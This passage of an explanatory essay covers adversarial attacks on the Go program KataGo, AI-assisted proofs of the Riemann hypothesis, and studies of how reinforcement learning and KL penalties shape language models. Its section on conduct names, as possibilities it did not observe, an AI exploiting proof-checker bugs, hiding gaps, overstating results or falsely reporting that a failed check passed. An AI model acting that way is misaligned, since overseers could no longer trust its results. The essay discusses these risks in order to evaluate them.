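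- The researchers also ran nine rounds in which KataGo and an opponent took turns learning to beat each other. The final opponent won 42% of games at the same search setting. A fresh one, with under 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% when KataGo searched 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096.
- They also replaced KataGo's type of network, in case it judged groups of stones too locally to recognize a large ring. The new system played at the level of top professionals and lost 78% of games to an opponent adapted to it.

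These rings all look much alike to a person, and a novice can learn to defend against them in a few minutes. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likely remaining cause, because a system that plays only against an equal copy of itself may stop exploring. They suggest training against a more varied population of opponents. The defenses did increase the compute needed for attacks, and defending against any one fixed attack took little compute, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually remove the vulnerability.

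Strong players can also beat KataGo by playing well, if they start with a lead. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human, won a three-game match 2–1. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, he received a two-stone handicap worth about 17 points and had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. The Korean journalist 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* that Shin lost the first game badly after KataGo surprised him with its early moves. In the second he opened with a long, well-studied sequence that settled much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. He won that game by 4.5 points and the last by 11.5.

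## New mathematics produced from ordinary requests

Mathematics, like Go, has an exact test of success, but it has no fixed list of moves. A proof is valid only if every step follows from what came before, yet a mathematician or a language model can invent an object, change the question or borrow a method from another field. In 2026, models did this well enough to settle famous open problems, and one of the advances began with a request anyone could have typed.

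### A real stab at the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function starts from the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, where s can be a complex number, with a real part and an imaginary part. Mathematicians extend the function to values of s for which the sum has no finite total. Its zeros, the values of s where the function equals zero, determine how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from one well-understood family, every zero has a real part of 1/2 and so lies on one vertical line. Mathematicians who could not prove this worked on weaker questions, such as what share of the zeros must be on the line. Until August 2026 the best proven minimum was 41.6%.

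That month Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of its model Claude had raised the minimum to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked it to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. In its first session, the model came up with and tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, other instances of Claude that each took on part of the work. They ran 2,400 shell commands, wrote hundreds of Python scripts, made thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed one another's arguments. Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going". The model wrote 31 million tokens over the two sessions.

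The prompt was about as familiar as a mathematical prompt can be, since people have written about the Riemann hypothesis for more than 150 years. But the model answered a different question. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* explains that even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the critical line would not settle the hypothesis, because a vanishingly small share could still lie elsewhere.

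Most of the ideas were old. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery introduced techniques for studying how the zeros are distributed along the line, but he assumed that the hypothesis was true. More recently Aryan, and then Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, found ways to use those techniques without the assumption. Claude combined their results with a paper that Bombieri published in 2000.

It did so using a quadratic form, a rule that assigns a number to each function in some collection, much as x² − y² assigns a number to each point on a plane. The form comes from André Weil, and number theorists were already working with it. Zeros on the line produce a part of the collection where the form is positive, and zeros off the line produce a part where it is negative. *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a survey from February, describes a deep connection between the form and information theory.

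Claude then wrote down an inequality that limits the form using two totals. The simplest inequality of this type shows how that can work. One can summarize a quadratic form as a list of positive and negative numbers, one for each independent direction. If their sum is positive, then

number of positive entries ≥ (sum of the entries)² / (sum of their squares)

The list 3, 2, 1, −1 has a sum of 5, and its squares add up to 15. The number of positive entries must therefore be at least 5²/15, so at least two are positive (in fact, three are). We can get this bound from the two totals without finding the individual entries, and number theorists are familiar with computing such totals from the primes. According to Anthropic, the new step was to treat the whole collection at once, with its positive and negative parts together, and to let the different directions interact.

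So the steps were mostly known, but the strategy that combined them was new relative to published mathematics. That doesn't establish how improbable the strategy was among the model's own outputs. The 650 failed ideas would suggest a success rate below about 0.5% per idea if they had been independent attempts, but one failed idea surely influenced the next, and the second session worked differently from the first.

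### How the Riemann hypothesis was proved

Anthropic did not expect the August techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that he also saw no way to get from them to a proof. The November proof used a different method.

By then AI had already come closer to the full conjecture. In October OpenAI released a proof of what Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) calls the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Human experts have since unpacked the argument. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof shows that no zero outside the well-understood family lies more than 3/8 from the line.

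Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic who had helped to check the August result, announced the full proof on November 20. He described the work in a four-page note, which *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. The argument derives from Stepanov's method, which proves a simpler analogue of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. Part of that proof bounds the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial that has every solution as a root many times over. A polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, counting repeats, so if each solution is a root m times, there are at most D/m solutions. For example, if the degree is 1,000 and each solution is a root 20 times, there are at most 50 solutions.

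One confirms that a root repeats by differentiating the polynomial. Applying this argument to the primes seems to require differentiating whole numbers, which has no obvious meaning. Alpöge writes that he had been combining two different ideas in a toy version of the problem, and that he guided the work to the matching situation for the primes. This led him and Claude to consider chains of theta lifts, operations that carry a highly symmetrical function from one setting to another. Each lift would imitate a repeated root. For a sum over the prime powers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 lifts when X is one million.

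Alpöge expected this suggestion to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and he says there were tens of similar moments. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reads the note as crediting Claude with the whole idea of using a chain. But the passage Mowshowitz quotes credits Claude only with the chain's length, and says earlier ideas "led us" to the chain. That is a smaller contribution, but it may still have been decisive.

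The human guidance also makes this a less clear case of a new output from a familiar prompt. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes the journalist Konstantin Kakaes's contrast between OpenAI's October release, which contained 377 results, most of them from a single prompt, and the months Alpöge spent guiding Claude. By the end, Alpöge's prompts must have been full of mathematics that he and Claude had only just worked out, which would make the input novel as well as the output.

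### Seventeen million lines and no paper

Alpöge released the proof only as code in Lean, a language that lets a program check each step of a formal proof. Maier reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files, about 17 million lines and some 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no comments explaining what any of them is for. Alpöge also has a prose draft, which he chose not to publish. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he put the draft at about 60,000 pages and said his earlier figure of more than 250,000, which many news reports had repeated, was a joke. On November 23 Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the argument from beginning to end.

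Checking the proof took about a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the volunteers who maintain Lean's shared mathematical library and the wider Lean community declared "full confidence" in it. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. Two separate tools confirmed that the final theorem matches the library's existing statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted, and several checking programs by different developers accepted the proof. One of these programs took less than half an hour, according to MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, which would be a concern if other people hadn't reached the same verdict.

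The archive also contains a proof of a generalized form of the hypothesis for one family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Maier points out that mathematicians often use the name "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" for a claim about broader families.

On the day of the announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the generalized hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that readers using AI models had reported problems in it. People could read Masullo's argument, unlike Alpöge's, but they could not rely on it as they could on Alpöge's.

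Formal acceptance will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Before paying, the institute requires a qualifying publication, at least two more years and general acceptance among mathematicians, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from before AI and that the institute had not decided what to do, as Forshaw (2026) reports in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. Mathematicians have meanwhile started explaining the proof to one another. Hundreds crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on December 1 to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne discuss it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

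### AI-assisted proofs that people can read

New results from AI need not be this hard to read. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) ranked three results of November 20 by how well people had digested them. He put the Riemann proof last, behind two results showing that certain equations for the motion of fluids can break down in finite time. The best digested result concerns the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu wrote that proof with heavy AI assistance, in a form that people can read.

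Part of the difference may come from the questions, since a single solution that breaks down is enough to settle the one about fluids, while a proof of the Riemann hypothesis has to rule out infinitely many possible exceptions. Length is a poor measure of novelty, because a huge proof can consist of routine steps and a short one can depend on a single unexpected object. An expert can identify which steps of a readable proof have precedents, but nobody can yet do that for 17 million lines of code.

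The other fluid result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. Tao recognized its general strategy as one that experts had expected to work. The researchers used a computer to build an approximate solution of a special shape, then proved that an exact solution lies nearby. So heavy use of AI can also produce an unprecedented proof by a strategy that people had foreseen.

### Recombination or new ideas

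Mathematicians and critics disagree about whether results like these contain new ideas or only rearrange old ones. Gary Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of claims about language models, made the most forceful case that they contain no new ideas. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, he called the proof amazing but stressed that it depended on extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician, and on a formal language and a library that hundreds of people had built. As far as he had heard, it introduced no new techniques or concepts. He compared it to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by brute force and led to little outside chess.

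The known details of the proof fit this view fairly well. After a very early look, Tao thought it used the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a set of conjectures linking distant parts of mathematics. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. But Marcus wrote two days after the proof's release, when nobody could explain it, so the lack of reported new techniques was weak evidence that it contained none. He also did not discuss the √X chain, which Alpöge had described in the note.

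Alpöge makes the strongest claim on the other side. He writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and that one of the ideas from the toy problem was already new and shocking. His firsthand account counts for a good deal, but he works for the company that makes Claude and admits that he has not mastered large parts of the argument.

Maynard is a better witness because he had no part in the work. He was discussing the August result, which is short enough for experts to study. He said the problem had needed "a new real idea", and the result seemed to supply one. He called it a genuinely interesting contribution, but also noted that AI tends to copy people's results and present them as its own. Two specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper before its release. The paper builds partly on Goldston's earlier work, so he was well placed to notice if Claude had merely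 repeated it.

Jeremy Howard could accept nearly all of this, since every component of the August proof closely resembles something in the literature. But the specialists who produced those components had not combined them this way. If the proof counts as recombination, so does much of human mathematics. A harder test of Howard's view would be to look for the nearest precedent for each decisive step in many AI proofs and in human proofs of similar difficulty.

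People's surprise is a poor guide to whether a proof is off-distribution. According to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, forecasters a week earlier had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis around 2035. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that Tao had guessed a team of humans and AI might manage it by 2050. Such forecasts reflect how unlikely people thought success was, rather than how unlikely the argument was under any reference distribution. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' Move 37 moment. Google calculated the odds of a person playing that move, but it is hard to see how anyone would calculate the odds of a person writing a given proof.

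Others think originality doesn't matter if people learn nothing from the result. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be intelligible and give people insight, and that the AI proofs have not met this standard. Tao (2026) had raised a related worry about fluid equations in September, writing that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil a problem as a source of further advances. These objections concern the proof's usefulness to mathematicians and don't show that it lacks new ideas, which could be in the code without anyone having found them yet.

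The worry about learned values applies whichever side of this argument is right, because a plan made entirely of familiar steps, like the van swap, can still treat somebody unfairly.

### What these cases show about conduct

Anthropic's account of the August work contains no sign that Claude behaved worse once its mathematics went beyond the literature. When Claude had a result, it assigned subagents to look for errors and counterexamples, and to prove the result again from scratch. It downloaded 54 papers to check whether anyone had already found it. It offered to write up the work and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. A careful researcher would do much the same. Claude also did not present its answer to an easier question as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

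A proof offers few opportunities to mistreat anyone, however. Misconduct here would mean something like hiding a gap, taking credit for other people's work or exploiting a bug in the proof checker. Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such a bug, though he saw no sign of it in this case. Joachim Breitner, who wrote one of the programs that checked the Riemann proof, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless explicitly asked to. The agreement of several independent checkers makes such an exploit very unlikely in the finished proof, but it cannot show whether the model tried one along the way and dropped it.

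Claude's behavior did change in one way. Anthropic reports that the model at first doubted it could make progress, possibly because its training text describes open problems as very hard and AI models as limited. Encouragement such as "believe in yourself" seems to have helped it past this. The doubt was misplaced and is not a moral value, but the model had probably absorbed it from training, and mild pressure from a user weakened it shortly before the model produced something new. The request did not test whether a tendency to avoid harming people would weaken as easily.

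Outsiders can examine the August case more closely, because Anthropic published detailed transcripts along with the paper and its formal version. They could count how often the model overstated a result or ran a command the task did not call for, both in the session with 650 failed ideas and in the one that succeeded. Sumner's encouragement came between the two sessions, so it might explain any difference. Anthropic also released Claude's explanation of how it reached the result, which is weaker evidence than the transcripts because a model's account of where an idea came from may not match what happened.

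For the Riemann proof, Alpöge released a short note and uncommented code. The code includes the steps that were kept but omits the abandoned attempts and the instructions Claude received. If Claude had ignored an instruction or told Alpöge that a failed check had passed, a reader could not find out even by reading all 17 million lines.

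## How far reinforcement learning carries a model beyond pretraining

Outsiders can't tell how rare the successful ideas in the Riemann proof were among everything Claude tried, but researchers can measure such rarity in smaller models with public weights. They give a model the same problem hundreds or thousands of times, before and after reinforcement learning, and count the correct answers. They can also use the counts to test Jeremy Howard's view, which would gain support if reinforcement learning only made the base model's existing answers more frequent.

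### One round of training with verifiable rewards

A verifiable reward is a training score that a program computes, for example by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running code against a test suite. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to one problem, often eight. The program gives each correct answer a 1 and each wrong answer a 0. Training then works out how each answer did relative to its group:

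advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one answer in eight is correct, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The correct answer gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong one gets about −0.38. The algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answer and lowers it for those in the wrong ones, sometimes with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

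Every token in an answer gets the same credit, so when the answer is correct, training also makes any lucky guess or clumsy step in it more likely. If a plan for a van's delivery round scores well for speed, training would also reinforce the step that fills one customer's hallway with parcels.

An answer that the model never samples gets no score, so training can't reinforce it directly. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026; RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) calculates that if an answer has a probability of 0.002, a group of eight samples will miss it about 98.4% of the time. If all eight are wrong, each has an advantage of zero, and the model learns little or nothing from that problem in that round.

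Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, derive how fast a single choice of token should grow. A model computes each token's probability from an internal score, and their formula for the expected change in that score simplifies to

expected change = η × π × (A − Ā)

Here η is the step size, π is the token's current probability, A is its advantage and Ā is the average advantage over all the tokens the model might choose. Because the update is proportional to π, a good choice that the model makes 30% of the time gets 300 times the boost of an equally good one that it makes once in 1,000. A right-or-wrong reward doesn't favor an original proof over a routine one that is just as reliably correct, so the routine one, which starts out more probable, gains more probability. A graded reward, such as parcels delivered per hour, can favor a rare plan if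 it is better.

Training can make rare answers common in this way. In the delivery example, it raised the van swap from 1 plan in 1,000 to 600 in 1,000. If the odds of a swap rise by 10% after each round in which one appears and scores well, this increase takes about 77 such rounds. Each round samples eight plans, so at first only about one round in 125 includes a swap. The full increase therefore takes roughly 1,400 rounds on this request, and about half of them pass before swaps are twice as common. If the base model had proposed a swap once in a billion tries, the first one would take about 125 million rounds to appear.

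Real training uses thousands of problems, and each update changes the same shared weights, so training on one problem can make a rare answer to another more or less probable. Making wrong answers less probable also shifts some probability to answers the model has not sampled, though most of it goes to those that were already fairly common.

### Measuring what a model could already do

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then

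pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 0.001, a single attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time, but the chance of at least one success is about 23% in 256 attempts and 64% in 1,024. To get a steadier estimate, researchers usually draw n samples, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. They calculate the share of all possible sets of k samples that include a correct answer, which is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

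Pass@1 measures what a model usually does, while pass@k with a large k comes closer to measuring what it can do. A base model may be able to solve a problem but ramble or make a mistake on most attempts. If it succeeds a few times in 1,000, reinforcement learning may only have made an existing ability reliable.

Even with a large k, failing every attempt doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. If a model fails 1,024 times in a row, we can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 0.3%. More attempts also give a model more chances to guess a short numerical answer, so a correct answer may come from bad reasoning.

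### Problems gained and problems lost

The dispute over what reinforcement learning adds took shape in April 2025, when Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that models trained with it solved more problems in one attempt but fewer when given many attempts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 competition problems. The share of those problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. On 821 problems held back from training, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3% and pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%.

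They found the same pattern in coding and visual problems, and in models with up to 32 billion parameters. On a 30-problem mathematics competition, another trained version of the 7B model solved 19 problems, all among the 23 that its base model solved. Lucky guessing explains little of the base model's success. The researchers read its answers to 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and for 24 of them found at least one answer with sound reasoning.

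Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the trained models' lines of reasoning were all present in the base model. Pass@k can't establish that, because it measures whether a problem is solved, not how. If a trained model found a new proof of something the base model proves in the usual way, its score would be the same. They also checked how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model, and found them about as probable as the base model's own more typical answers. But this check covered 16 answers to each of two problems, and its measure, perplexity, averages over all the tokens in an answer. In a 1,000-token answer, a single step with a probability of one in a million would raise perplexity by only about 1.4%.

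*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models problem by problem, usually with thousands of attempts at each. One was ProRL, a 1.5B model given unusually long reinforcement learning. Its starting model had already learned from a stronger model's worked answers, so it was not strictly a base model. The second version of ProRL solved 48 problems that its starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that its starting model did solve. Both solved another 2,388.

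The gains in reliability were much larger. On a hard graph-coloring task, the first version of ProRL was right 96% of the time on one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both solved every problem when given 2,048 attempts at each. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL was right 28% of the time on one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts per problem it solved 30% of the problems, while the starting model solved 40%.

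A model can learn to solve some new problems even when the total number it can solve falls. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and followed 265 problems that it had failed to solve in 256 attempts. After two passes through the training data, the model solved 70 of them. After twenty, it solved only 38, and it could no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems it could solve at the start.

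| Trained model | Study | Attempts per problem | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2, 1.5B | Wu and colleagues | 1,024 or more | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7B | Wu and colleagues | 1,024 or more | 28 | 56 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | Wu and colleagues | 1,024 or more | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo 2, 1B | Wu and colleagues | 256 | 83 | 104 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B, after twenty passes | Yuan and colleagues | 256 | 38 | 152 |

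Chance accounts for some of these changes. Of the 70 early gains, 43 rested on a single correct answer in 256. If the model's ability had not changed, a single success would be equally likely to fall before or after training. Five successes would all fall after training only about 3% of the time, and only three of the 70 gains had at least five. The losses are better established, since 32 of the lost problems had at least five correct answers before training. Chance would also produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain 152 against 38.

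Yuan and colleagues attribute the losses to practice on problems the model can already solve. If one answer in eight is correct, pass@256 is almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem can't meaningfully raise pass@256, but it keeps concentrating the model's output on the answers it already gives most often. Between the fifth and twentieth training passes, average pass@1 on two harder sets of problems rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

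Training only on problems where all eight answers had failed raised pass@256 on the harder sets above the starting model's. This version of training penalized wrong answers even when there was no right one to compare them with, so on these problems it could only make the failed answers less likely. The result suggests that a model can reach new answers without first being rewarded for them, though it comes from a single run of one 7B model.

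Yao and colleagues predict that longer training should eventually help. They argue that training first strengthens good answers that are already common, and that once these approach their ceiling, a better answer that the model samples occasionally can start to displace them. But gains shrank with more training in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues. They also shrank in an experiment by Wu and colleagues, where new successes on a set of olympiad problems fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while losses rose from 22 to 61. Neither experiment rules out a recovery after much longer training.

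### Problems the starting model could not solve

In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) measured only what models gained from training. They collected 181 high-school-level problems, each of which at least one open model of up to 8 billion parameters had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. They then tested each trained model on the problems that the model it was trained from had failed to solve. Three 1.5B models trained with reinforcement learning solved between 5% and 10% of 115 such problems, and a 7B model solved 21% of 99.

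Some of this may be luck too, because the unchanged starting model would probably have solved a few of these problems in another 1,024 attempts. A correct answer with a probability of 0.001 per attempt has a 36% chance of not appearing in the first 1,024 attempts, and then a 64% chance of appearing in the next 1,024. For the 1.5B models, 5% to 10% is only six to eleven problems.

Models can learn to solve many more of these problems from worked answers. Two models trained on a stronger model's worked answers solved 59% and 66% of the problems their base models had failed. They differed from the others in size and training, so the comparison is only rough. Wu and colleagues made a fairer comparison, using a single starting model and dataset. The starting model solved 63% of a set of university-level science and mathematics problems within 256 attempts. Training on worked answers raised this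 to 67%, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 55%. So the model could learn more than it did from reinforcement learning, which failed to find good answers to reward.

### How solid the losses are

In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) tested whether the reported reversals were larger than chance would produce. In a true reversal, the trained model is clearly ahead with few attempts and clearly behind with many. Of nine public trained models, including four that Yue and colleagues had relied on, only one met this standard, and only narrowly. None met it after correcting for multiple tests.

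Limits on answer length also distorted the comparison. If a model runs out of tokens before giving its final answer, the answer counts as wrong. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one starting model ran out on 30.6% of its answers and its trained version on 12.2%. No reversal appeared at that limit, but a statistically supported one appeared on the same 1,000 problems when both models had about 32,000 tokens.

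Yang then ran a cleaner test on 1,060 competition problems with the longer limit. Two 1.5B models fell behind their starting model at between about 10 and 60 attempts, but two 7B models showed no clear loss. In separate training runs from one 1.5B base model, all four models trained with reinforcement learning fell behind it at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096. So the narrowing does occur in at least some small models, although many of the published graphs were weak evidence for it.

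The losses are also uneven across problems. Before training, one model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. On average, hard problems became easier, and the whole loss came from the 2% to 3% of problems where the trained model kept repeating the same wrong answer. Giving the trained model as many as 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue from usually didn't help.

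### Side effects on other tasks

Rewarding one kind of success can also change what a model can do on other tasks. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, trained an 8B model on mathematics and then tested whether it followed explicit instructions, such as those about format and length. The share of answers that followed the instructions rose by 6.5 percentage points. But the share of requests with at least one compliant answer in 32 fell by 9.8 points, because more requests now got compliant answers either every time or never.

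This matters for the order in which developers train a model. When Wei and colleagues trained for instruction-following first and mathematics second, the share of math problems with a mixture of right and wrong answers fell from 33.6% to 1.6% within 20 steps, which left the model almost nothing to learn from in further training. About half the problems had only wrong answers by then. Similarly, if training for speed made considerate van rounds extremely rare, the model might never produce one during a later stage that rewarded consideration. This is an extrapolation, since following a word limit is very different from treating customers fairly.

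Most of the measured changes reordered the base model's existing preferences. At the points in an answer where training had changed the model most, at least 89% of the trained model's most likely tokens had been among the base model's top three. The first token of an answer was sometimes an exception. After instruction-following training, the most likely opening for competition problems was one to which the two base models had given average probabilities of only 1.9% and 0.4%. The trained models now tended to answer at once instead of working through the problem, so they solved fewer problems. Training had not rewarded that habit on mathematics, so it had carried over from a different kind of task.

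### From small open models to frontier systems

In the small models, reinforcement learning mostly selected from what earlier training had made possible. That supports part of Howard's view, but selection can still change a model's behavior a great deal. A few dozen of the base model's van rounds would probably include no swaps, yet swaps could be the normal plan after reinforcement learning.

These results are weaker evidence about the systems that produced the new mathematics. The largest model in these studies had 32 billion parameters, and Yuan and colleagues trained for only 140 steps on about 7,500 problems. The training scored each answer only once, at the end. Yue and colleagues suggest that models might get past their base models' limits with more training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment. Claude had roughly that kind of interaction when it worked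 on the zeta function, running thousands of checks and revising its approach, but we can't infer from this how Anthropic had trained it.

Net losses were smaller in the larger models, but this may not mean that the narrowing fades with scale, because the larger starting models already solved most of the test problems and had less room for gains. The problems in MATH-Beyond are also not hard for stronger systems. Mayilvahanan and colleagues kept a problem only if o4-mini or GPT-5-mini, two of OpenAI's smaller models, solved it within two attempts. Those models may succeed because of better pretraining, more reinforcement learning or both, and their scores don't distinguish between these causes.

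Outsiders can't run the same comparison on Claude, because Anthropic doesn't release its base models. Even Anthropic would struggle to run it on the whole August project. Repeating 31 million tokens of work 1,024 times would take about 32 billion tokens, and a base model would probably stop working coherently long before the end of the project. A model trained with reinforcement learning may also get further by combining skills it learned separately, which tests on short problems would largely miss.

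Testing a single step would take much less work. Anthropic could give the base model the August proof up to the decisive inequality, sample the next step 1,024 times and have number theorists look for the idea among the results. If it appeared even a few times, the model could already propose that step after pretraining. If it never appeared, the trained model would have found a step that its base model proposes less than about 0.3% of the time, even when given the argument leading up to it.

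## What a KL penalty limits and what it lets through

Developers who worry that reinforcement learning will change a model too much can add a penalty to the training objective. The penalty is usually based on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. It limits strange outputs less strictly than it appears to, and many developers have stopped using it.

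### The objective and its solution

For a given prompt, let base(y) be the probability that the base model gives to an output y, and policy(y) the probability that the trained model gives it. The divergence is the average logarithm of their ratio, taken over the outputs that the policy produces:

KL(policy ‖ base) = Σ policy(y) × ln(policy(y) / base(y))

Training then tries to maximize

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ base)

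where β is the price of one nat in units of reward. The reference is often the model after training on worked examples rather than the base model itself. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why developers added the penalty. In that kind of training, the rewards come from a reward model that imitates people's judgments imperfectly, and a policy that drifts too far may exploit its weaknesses.

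We can work out the best policy from one observation. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one output to another can't raise the total, so reward(y) − β × ln(policy(y) / base(y)) must be the same for every output. Rearranging gives

policy(y) = base(y) × exp(reward(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the full derivation.

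An output with zero probability under the base model stays at zero, because zero times any factor is zero. But a language model gives every text some probability, so how rare an output remains depends on the size of the factor exp(reward / β).

Suppose the base model proposes a van swap in one delivery plan out of 1,000, and a swap scores one point more than any other plan. If β is 1, the odds of a swap rise by a factor of about 2.7, so fewer than 3 plans in 1,000 include one. If β is 0.137, about 600 in 1,000 do. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value in training with verifiable rewards and treats 1 as an unusually strong penalty. At 0.04 the factor is e^25, or about 72 billion, so the trained model would almost always propose even a plan the base model proposes once in a billion tries. In practice, training usually computes the penalty token by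 token and often rescales the rewards, so these figures are only a rough guide.

They also describe the optimum, which training may never reach. *SAGE* (2026) argues that the penalty effectively keeps training from finding lines of reasoning that the reference model rarely samples.

Outputs with equal rewards keep their relative frequencies. If a routine proof has a probability of 10% and a novel one has a probability of one in a million, and the checker accepts both, the novel one stays 100,000 times rarer however small β is. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that with pass-or-fail rewards, the ideal solution approaches the base model restricted to its correct answers as β approaches zero.

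A real network can't match that ideal exactly, and the objective then favors a high success rate over variety. Dymetman illustrates this with five possible outputs, three of them correct. One imperfect policy is right 93% of the time and keeps the correct answers close to their original proportions. Another is right 98% of the time but gives 88% of its probability to a single answer. With a small enough β, the second policy scores better. This may partly explain why trained models fell behind their base models when given many attempts.

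### How much change a few nats allow

To price a single change, we can sort all outputs into those that have some feature and those that don't. If training raises the share with the feature from p to q and leaves the proportions within each group alone, the formula in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reduces to

KL = q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

When q is 1, the KL divergence is −ln p. A policy that always chose a move with a p of one in 10,000, the figure Google gave for AlphaGo's move 37, would therefore have a divergence of 9.2 nats.

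| Change from the reference model | Cost in nats |
|---|---|
| Drop a step that half of all plans contain | 0.69 |
| Raise an output from 1 in 1,000 to 600 in 1,000 | 3.5 |
| Always choose a one-in-10,000 move | 9.2 |
| Raise a one-in-a-million output to 76% | 10 |
| Always choose a one-in-a-million output | 13.8 |

These KL figures apply to a whole answer, but developers often track the average per token. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 100 nats over 10,000 tokens. That is enough for the trained model to always produce a text to which the reference model gives a probability of about 4 in 10^44. Over the 31 million tokens that Claude wrote while working on the zeta function, the same average would add up to 310,000 nats.

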